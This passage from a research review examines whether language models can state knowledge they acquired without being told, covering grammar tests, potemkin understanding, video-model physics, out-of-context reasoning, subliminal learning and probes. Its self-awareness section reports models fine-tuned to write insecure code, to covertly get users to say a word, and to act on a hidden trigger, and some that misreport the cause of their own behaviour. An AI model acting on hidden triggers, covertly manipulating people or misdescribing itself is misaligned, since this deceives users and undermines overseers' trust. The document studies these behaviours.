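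All the models scored above chance by both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better on the direct measurement, while larger ones did better when asked. So the pattern Hu and Levy found does not hold for large models, at least on overall accuracy. But the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25.

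### Whether a model consults itself

A model could answer a question about grammar correctly by using general information about English, including the contents of grammar books, rather than the knowledge it uses when it writes. Song and colleagues therefore looked for privileged self-access. A model has this if its answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model.

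An example with people shows why the second model is needed. Suppose Anna's description of her taste in films predicts which films her twin sister will enjoy as accurately as it predicts which ones Anna will enjoy. The description may be accurate, but that isn't evidence that Anna arrived at it by examining her own reactions.

For sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct score of a model is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

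and ΔMeta is the corresponding difference between the probabilities of the two possible answers to the question. When a prompt showed both sentences, the researchers asked it in both orders and averaged the results, in case a model tended to choose whichever came first. They then calculated how well model A's ΔMeta correlated with model B's ΔDirect, for every pairing of models and for each model with itself. Some of the OLMo models differed only in the random numbers from which their training began, which made them close to twins. The analysis used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since an item that every model gets right cannot reveal self-access.

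Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, so their answers contained information about what they had learned. But once the researchers controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, models predicted themselves slightly less well than they predicted others. The same was true when the researchers analysed only the largest models.

A second experiment replaced grammar with word prediction, where the model only has to report which of two words it assigns the higher probability. Two of its four sets of 1,000 items came from Wikipedia and recent news. The other two consisted of nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, which have no correct continuation, so two models cannot agree on them merely because both have learned the right answer. This experiment also found no sign of self-access.

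Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is separate from the knowledge it uses to produce language. They concede that this is a null result and that other models, such as larger commercial ones, might behave differently. The correlations between answers and probabilities also never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so a small advantage for the model's own probabilities would be hard to detect. The models had no special training in self-description, and other researchers report that models can describe some behaviour they acquired through further training.

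These experiments give mixed evidence for the claim that a model cannot state what it knows. The large models can usually say which sentence is better, so they can report the relevant fact about English, but the experiments have not shown that these reports draw on the states that guide the models' own writing. A similar gap appears in arithmetic, where a model can give a textbook account of an addition that it carried out by another method. Judging a sentence is also a weak form of statement, because a speaker who rejects "the keys is" may still be unable to say what rule it breaks.

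### When asking works better

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested a pattern that most speakers follow but cannot describe, in which stress determines what "only" applies to. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend, and nothing else to anyone. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false (capitals mark stress).

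Pasternak wrote 282 minimal pairs of this kind and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold type and italics. He tested seventeen models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 35 billion parameters. Every model's probabilities favoured the correct stress more often than chance. For the smaller models, probabilities gave higher scores than questioning the model did, but for several larger models, asking which of two sentences was better gave the higher score. The largest Gemma model reached 91.7% and 95.3% on two versions of the question, well above the score from its probabilities.

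His explanation is that models seldom add bold type or capitals without a reason, so both sentences of a pair are improbable as output, which obscures the difference between them. A model answering a question only has to read the marked sentences. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of punctuation around the stressed word, which a model would be even less likely to produce. Scores from probabilities fell further than scores from the two-sentence questions, as he predicted. They remained above chance for every model, so the models had learned something more general than how writers use capitals.

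These results count against treating probabilities as the only true measure of a model's knowledge of language. Pasternak sees two ways to interpret them if Song and colleagues are right that models do not introspect. The knowledge behind the answers could be merely factual, like knowing a recipe for bread, while the probabilities reflect the model's linguistic competence. Or the answers could draw on what the model uses to interpret text, and the probabilities on what it uses to produce text, as comprehension and production can differ in people. He thinks the second possibility should be taken seriously, but his experiment does not show which is correct.

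### What probability shows about grammar

The direct measurement also has critics. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was improbable when he wrote it, yet speakers recognise it as grammatical. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They add that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another.

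Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then a sum over the messages and errors that could have produced it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

If errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, the probability of a grammatical sentence depends almost entirely on its message. The ungrammatical partner s′ has the same likely message plus one error. This gives, approximately,

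log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where ε is the small probability of an error and A is roughly constant. When a researcher subtracts one line from the other, the message cancels out and only the cost of the error remains. Between unrelated sentences the messages do not cancel. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons.

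Hu and colleagues tested the consequences on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they had predicted, the two sentences of a pair tended to be probable or improbable together. Differences in probability within pairs also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of English minimal pairs. But a grammatical sentence chosen at random from the whole set outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

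This shows that a model can have a good grasp of grammar even if no threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The lack of a threshold isn't evidence of a good grasp, though, because a model with a poor grasp would lack one too. The correlation with human judgements is better evidence. Hu and colleagues answer the objection that people can judge a sentence without a partner to compare it with by arguing that a test has to suit what it tests. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it leaves open whether models can tell that a single sentence is ungrammatical, which researchers can investigate with probes.

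### Correct definitions and wrong applications

With grammar, models may do things they cannot state. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern, in which models state a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In one example, GPT-4o clearly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it acknowledges that the word doesn't rhyme.

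Their argument starts from exams. A person who misunderstands a concept usually does so in one of a few predictable ways, so an examiner can choose a few questions that rule all of them out. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if

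f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

If models can misunderstand concepts in ways people do not, they can pass a human exam without the understanding it is meant to test.

The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then asked each model to classify examples, to write an example that met some constraint, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The potemkin rate measures how often a model failed after giving a correct definition:

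| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | About 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | About 40% |

The first rate is double the actual share of errors, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. It does not mean that models fail more than half the time. The rates also varied by model, and when writing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 0.23 and Qwen2-VL had a rate of 0.62.

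Mancoridis and colleagues attribute these failures partly to incoherence, meaning that a model holds conflicting versions of the same concept. To measure this, they had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the output was an example. On a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.09 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04, so they judged their own examples quite consistently, yet both had high potemkin rates. Incoherence therefore cannot explain most of their failures.

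One objection is that a single definition is too weak a test of understanding, since a student can memorise it. The researchers simulated stricter keystones that also required correct answers to several classification questions, and found that this improved performance on further questions only modestly. They also hold that people cannot exhibit potemkins, but this follows from how they define a keystone, which is a related objection that is harder to answer. Ryle's chess pupil can recite every maxim and still plays badly. If a definition is not a keystone for people like him, then knowing the words without being able to apply them is a familiar human failing.

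The models may also fail the application tasks simply because the tasks are difficult. Applying a definition can require abilities that have little to do with the concept. Someone may know exactly what a Shakespearean sonnet is and be unable to write fourteen lines of iambic pentameter. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but scores from people on the same tasks would be more convincing. The objection applies less to classification than to writing, and the models were wrong about a quarter of the time on classification.

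All these rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) is related to *Potemkin Understanding* but uses a different task. The researchers altered definitions of technical terms to make them wrong, then asked models whether they were correct. No model caught the error in 69 of the altered definitions. Both reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, accepted another 78 that at least one other model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model's intermediate steps identified the flaw, but the model accepted the definition anyway. This suggests that extra reasoning does not reliably make a model's verdict match what it has just written, but the study did not measure how well newer models apply concepts they can define.

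A potemkin appears to be propositional knowledge without the matching know-how. An intellectualist could say that the model lacks a practical grasp of the proposition, like a pupil who has only watched someone swim. On either view, a model's correct statement of a rule is poor evidence that the rule guides its behaviour.

### Surprise as a measure for video models

Infants cannot answer questions about physics, so developmental psychologists use the violation-of-expectation test. They show an infant two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts, the ball is gone. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign that the infants expected the ball to still be there.

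Researchers can run the same test on any model that predicts video. The model receives the first part of a video and predicts what comes next, and "surprise" is just a name for its prediction error:

surprise = distance(predicted continuation, actual continuation)

The two videos are alike except for the impossible event, so the model passes if its error is larger on the impossible one, which it can do without using words.

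In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this test to V-JEPA, a model from Meta. V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with parts hidden. An encoder network turns video into an internal representation, and a predictor network predicts the representation of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. The two networks learn together, so the encoder can drop details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves, and keep those that help with prediction.

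V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues also showed both videos in each pair to two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked which was impossible. These models, which answer in text, also scored only slightly better than untrained networks.

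The language models in that last comparison learned mainly from text, unlike V-JEPA, but they were also tested differently. They had to answer a question, while the researchers measured V-JEPA's prediction error directly. The work on grammar shows how much the method of testing can matter, and Garrido and colleagues warn that their results do not show that such language models cannot learn intuitive physics. The comparison between V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 is cleaner because both were tested the same way, though they still differed in training data and prediction target.

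V-JEPA's success was also uneven. Garrido and colleagues compared a version trained on instructional videos with untrained networks on each physical principle. The trained model did clearly better on whether objects persist when hidden, keep their shape, and need support. It showed no significant gain for solidity, collisions or constancy of colour on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel-lab. They suspect that V-JEPA processes too few frames per second to follow precise interactions between objects.

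V-JEPA was trained on video, so nobody had stated to it the principles it succeeded on. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of video scored above chance on IntPhys. This is stronger evidence for the claim about source than any from a language model trained on the web. Garrido and colleagues also take the result as a challenge to the "core knowledge" hypothesis, which holds that humans have innate systems for representing objects. It shows that a network can learn some of these expectations about objects without having them built in, though infants may still acquire them differently. The claim about report holds trivially, because V-JEPA produces no language.

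### The harder benchmark

The original IntPhys videos show simple shapes in plain settings. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 new videos with realistic lighting, varied backgrounds and, in many of them, a moving camera. In every scene, something is hidden for a while, often for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

The videos come in sets of four to stop models from relying on surface features. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either continues straight or changes direction. Only two of the four videos show possible events, the one where the ball goes straight on the clear path and the one where it changes direction on the blocked path. A model that responds only to the bricks, or only to the ball's route, will be right half the time.

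| | How researchers tested it | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Prediction error | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Prediction error | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Prediction error | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Question in words | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | Rating of plausibility | Not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

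V-JEPA's accuracy falls from 98% on IntPhys to little better than guessing, even though Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run on the main set, which raises the scores. So the IntPhys result did not reflect a general grasp of how objects behave. The model may have learned expectations that hold only for simple scenes, or the older videos may have been solvable by shortcuts.

Limited memory may also explain the poor results. These predictive models typically process 16 to 32 frames at a time, and the videos last about ten seconds. If an object stays hidden for long, the frames that showed it may no longer be available when it should reappear. The benchmark does not distinguish between a model that has lost those frames and one that does not expect hidden objects to still exist. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

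### Memorised cases, shortcuts and the difficulty of a question

Researchers can make memorisation less likely in several ways. Hu and Levy took some of their sentences from news articles published after their models' training data ended. Mancoridis and colleagues used poems from recent competitions, and Bordes and colleagues keep the answers to 344 of their videos secret. But a new sentence can closely resemble an old one. BLiMP builds its sentences from templates and has been public since 2020, so success on it may reflect familiarity with the templates as much as a grasp of the rule.

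Shortcuts are harder to exclude, because the experimenter has to think of them. Pasternak removed the context from his sentences, which should have made the correct stress impossible to guess, but the larger models still scored slightly above chance. One likely reason is that writers stress nouns more often than words like "the". The effect was too small to explain his main results. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks also scored above chance on the GRASP videos about support, averaging 58%, which can only come from a bias in the videos.

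The difficulty of a question can hide knowledge that a model has. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that the gap between how models do when questioned and how they do when their probabilities are measured directly narrows as models grow, which fits the idea that smaller models struggle with the question itself. Most of the tests above required an immediate answer, whereas many current models can reason at length first and might report more if they did. Checking this would require comparing their answers with their probabilities, which most companies do not give outsiders. Outsiders can therefore make the comparison mostly for open models, and not for many of the most capable systems.

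As with Budding's toy network, even perfect scores on both measurements could come from either a shared mechanism or a memorised list. Testing on new sentences helps to tell the two apart only if the experimenter knows the sentences are new, which is rarely certain for a model trained on much of the web. The surest solution is to choose the model's training data in advance.

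## Training experiments in which the content is never stated

Researchers can fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on examples they choose. To be sure the model has never read the answer to a test question, they invent something for it to learn and check that no example states it. Then they test whether the model has learned it anyway. This is the most direct test of the claim about source.

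Researchers can guarantee only that the fine-tuning data never states the content, because the model keeps what it learned in earlier training. The content therefore has to be something the model cannot have seen before, such as which city an invented code name stands for. Researchers also need a comparison showing how often a model would give the right answer without having learned the content.

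### A city learned from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. "City 50337" was a code name for Paris. Identifying the city takes several such statements. One distance places it on a circle around Sydney, a distance from a second city narrows it to at most two points where the circles cross, and a third usually decides between them.

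The other hidden cities were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. About 5,000 examples for each gave its distance or compass direction from a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not succeed by naming a close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances to stop the model from matching them with exact figures it had memorized. They trained ten models, each with different code names.

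They then asked the models which city a code name stood for, what country it was in and what people ate there. No training example contained such a question, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When picking a local food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct one a probability of 57%.

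A model might often answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous, so Treutlein and colleagues measured how often it gave the same answer for the other code names. The fine-tuned models consistently beat this baseline. A GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning essentially failed, even with up to 200 of the training statements in its prompt. The researchers infer that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the cities during training rather than by recalling distances when asked.

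The models were better at naming a city than at using its identity to estimate distances. For new cities more than 2,000 km away, their estimates were off by 283 km on average, but they did worse on nearer cities. A person who had realised that City 50337 was Paris would know that Brussels is close. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training data. Whatever the cause, the models did not use a city's identity in every relevant question, so they only partly met Davies's requirement of a shared mechanism.

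Four other tasks had the same design.

| Task | What each training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities separated a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models |
| Functions | An input and output of a named function | The function, such as x + 14 | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but trouble with those that both multiply and add |
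| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no name | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, though above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of some hidden values was odd | Each value, 0 or 1 | 80% probability on the correct values |

The coin task shows how much evidence training can combine, since telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models did badly on the mixture task, the only one without a code name to which they could attach their conclusion. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where both were tested. Both models are old, and Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable.

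Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated some of these tasks on an open model, Gemma 3 12B, and looked for what the training had changed. They got much the same results by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations wherever the code name occurred. They hypothesize that the model already represents Tokyo, for example, and that training moves the code name towards that representation. If so, the link between the name and the city is the only thing the model learns without being told. It had learned about Japanese food earlier, from text that stated it.

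However, the hypothesis fits the results only roughly. The vector Wang and colleagues learned was usually very different from the one they got by subtracting the code name's activations from those of the real name, and repeating the training produced different vectors. The effect also depended on the method, since the model gained almost no ability to identify cities or functions when they fine-tuned all the layers, but changing a single layer often worked.

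### Choices that reveal a disposition

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether a model can describe a tendency of its own that it acquired from examples. In one experiment, they trained a model on choices between options such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller but certain one. The model learned to take the risky option, though no example labelled it as risky. When the researchers asked it to describe its predisposition when choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking".

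In a second experiment, a model was trained to write insecure code. In a third, a model learned to get the other person in a conversation to say a particular word, such as "ring", without revealing this aim.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They asked, for example, whether the model preferred risk or safety, or whether the code it wrote was vulnerable. With a very small change to one layer, the models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words. A steering vector could again produce nearly the whole effect. But with a vector from the risk task, the models described their code correctly in only 18–22% of answers, so the training does not seem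 to have given them a general ability to describe themselves.

One explanation of these results involves no self-examination. Wang and colleagues found that, in a model trained to play safe, one of their vectors made words such as "cautious" and "reductions" more likely. A change that makes a model favour both cautious options and cautious words would lead it to choose safely and to call itself safe. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the stronger view that Betley's result requires privileged access to the model's own internals. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, leave both possibilities open. They note that the model could not have copied its self-description from the training data, but that training it to seek risks may also have trained it to describe itself as a risk-seeker.

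Their own experiment is harder to explain by a shift towards certain words. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, is buying a flat, and compares flats on five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. A random number between −100 and 100 gives the weight of each attribute, and he picks the option with the higher total:

score = Σᵢ (weight of attribute i × value of attribute i)

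The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, and the training data never stated the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from new choices it made. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each character and report how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation between reported and used weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights were random, so the models could not infer them from common sense about flats, and the same models scored 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning.

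So the models could partly report something quite detailed that nobody had told them. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The models were also describing characters they were imitating, which is less like a person describing her own taste in flats.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Such gains need careful interpretation because, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, sometimes so much that the model partly describes how it used to behave. On one set of questions, self-reports became more accurate after such training, but so did predictions based on the average behaviour of other models, because the trained model had become more typical.

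### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, the training data is related to what the model learns. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the properly formatted numbers and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than before the fine-tuning.

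van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher. Their control students learned from numbers by a teacher with no special preference. The effect varied greatly. A Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control, but Qwen students became less likely to name the elephant, dog or tiger after training on the numbers of teachers that loved those animals. A Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did little better than chance.

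Cloud's team found that the trait passed through numbers only if teacher and student started from the same model, and gave a mathematical reason why a shared start should help. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

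δ = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is a small positive number. The following product is positive if the student has moved in the teacher's direction and negative if it has moved away:

δ · Δ = η ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether x is a question about owls or a list of numbers. If the two models start from different weights, the result is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. This argument gives no estimate of how much of the trait the student will pick up.

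Later work suggests that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose starting weights and order of training data they could vary separately. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among the successes. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% succeeded and the median gain was 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

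Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from the fine-tuning method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, takes relatively little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction is of the same kind as the one in ROME but is usually built from more than one pair of vectors, and the number of pairs is called the rank. As Nief and colleagues increased the rank, the subliminal effect first grew and then shrank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to its 8.9% before training. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.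 The effect is real in some settings, but nobody has established how general it is.

### Whether a transmitted trait is knowledge

A fondness for owls is a disposition. It is neither true nor false, it does not help the student succeed at any task, and the student presumably learns nothing new about owls by acquiring it. The student may not even have acquired a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these studies use teachers that like the animal in question, so they cannot distinguish a student that likes owls from one that is merely more likely to bring them up. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to one steering vector, which is consistent with either explanation.

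A skill is a better candidate for knowledge because it can be done correctly or incorrectly. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) randomly generated a small neural network that turned four whole numbers into four others. Its formula had 420 parameters, and no text could have contained it. They used 50,000 examples to teach a language model to predict the network's outputs, then had this teacher model continue lists of words and answer general requests. They removed all responses containing digits or words from the task and trained a student model on the rest.

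The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best linear formula for each output accounted for 27%, so the student had learned a little of the network's nonlinear behavior. Two other random networks gave weaker results. The student also needed to see the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. A student that saw only the teacher's words learned to reply with four numbers, but they were useless as predictions.

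One model's skill at counting letters passed to a student model through answers to unrelated requests. After training on those answers, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a second version of the experiment. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. However, the student could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have strengthened an existing skill.

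The random network comes closest to the cyclist's case, because the student gets better at something that no one stated or demonstrated in its training data. But the network's formula does not count as unstatable on the strong reading, because the researchers could write down all 420 parameters.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Fine-tuning experiments do not show how a model acquired its abilities in its original training, where nobody controls what the text states. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied this by taking answers that two models had given and estimating which training documents had contributed to them.

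The exact way to measure a document's contribution would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model, by calculating how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

The rightmost factor, ∇L, describes how the document pushes the model's weights. Next, H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the training data, which constrains some changes more than others, to estimate where the weights would settle. Finally, ∇f converts the change in weights into a change in f, the log probability of the answer.

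Ruis and colleagues scored five million documents for their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
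|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find answers to some of the steps in the sample, but in documents that had not ranked highly. Documents that were influential for one question also tended to be influential for others that used the same method with different numbers. Documents showing how to calculate the slope of a line, in code or mathematical notation, were among the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

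This is good evidence that the models did not look up their answers to these questions. It is weaker evidence that they learned anything unstated, because many of the influential documents gave the formula for a slope. Only the answer for a particular pair of points was unstated. Unlike Ryle's chess pupil, the models had read the rule and could apply it.

The method also has serious limits. The five million documents are a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The calculation covers only the feedforward parts of the network and ignores the effects of fine-tuning. Some of the similarity between questions came from how the solutions were laid out. In a separate check, retraining a model without the highest-scoring documents lowered its accuracy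 more than retraining it with random documents removed, but that check used fine-tuning data.

### What the models could then state

Models in these experiments acquired several kinds of content that their fine-tuning data did not state, and could put some of it into words.

| Content | What the fine-tuning data contained | Whether the model could state it |
|---|---|---|
| Which city a code name stands for | Distances and directions | In 56% of answers |
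| A simple function | Inputs and outputs | Usually, for the simplest |
| A tendency to take risks | Choices | Nearly always |
| The weights of five attributes | Choices | Roughly |
| A tendency to take risks only after a trigger | Choices with and without the trigger | Not in Wang and colleagues' replication |
| The outputs of a random network | Unrelated words and answers | The test required only the outputs |

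The models did best with contents for which they already had a word or a short formula, such as "Paris", "x + 14" or "risky". Unlike Polanyi's cyclist, a model that has worked out a city from its distances to other places can often name it. The experiments therefore support the claim that models can learn things their training data never states, but count against the claim that models cannot put such knowledge into words.

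Models can state a learned tendency more easily than the condition that triggers it. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The trained model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but its reports of having such a trigger were less accurate than the original model's. Betley's team had obtained better reports from other models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes models that correctly named a behaviour they had learned but then invented a condition for it, such as being greeted in Spanish.

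Training can even widen the gap between how a model behaves and how well it describes that behavior. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning a model to leave out certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. But the model was bad at listing them even before the training, and the failure was specific to that request. Another form of self-report was more accurate than a probe of the model's activations at predicting which ingredients it would avoid.

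## Reading unstated knowledge from a model's activations

A model's activations can carry information that never appears in its answers, and researchers look for it by training a probe on them. This works even for models that produce no language, such as a network trained only on the moves of a board game. But a probe is itself a model that learns from examples, so its accuracy may come partly from its own training.

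### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. A word like "love" can be either, so the activations would have to reflect its context. The researcher runs many sentences through the model and, for each word, saves the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h. A person has labeled each word as a noun or a verb. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

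The probe calculates

P(noun) = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns the total into a probability. With the invented values h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the probe gives the word a probability of 0.73 of being a noun.

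At first w and b are arbitrary. Training adjusts them to maximize the probability the probe assigns to the correct labels. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that were not used in training.

The probe is linear because it only adds up weighted activations. Its weights, w, define a direction in activation space, and nouns lie further along it than verbs. A nonlinear probe has at least one extra layer, so it can find information that the model stores in a more complicated way, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

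### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn on its own. Their control task gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a preposition. The model cannot have learned these labels, so they reasoned that a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

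| Invented example | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Probe B | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

Probe B is more accurate, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as easily as real ones, so its 97% accuracy is poor evidence that the model distinguishes nouns from verbs. Probe A's 92% is better evidence because that probe is much worse at learning arbitrary labels.

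Hewitt and Liang found much the same contrast in ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, while a probe with one extra layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on random labels to 80.6% and hardly affected accuracy on parts of speech. Researchers had often used much larger probes than they needed.

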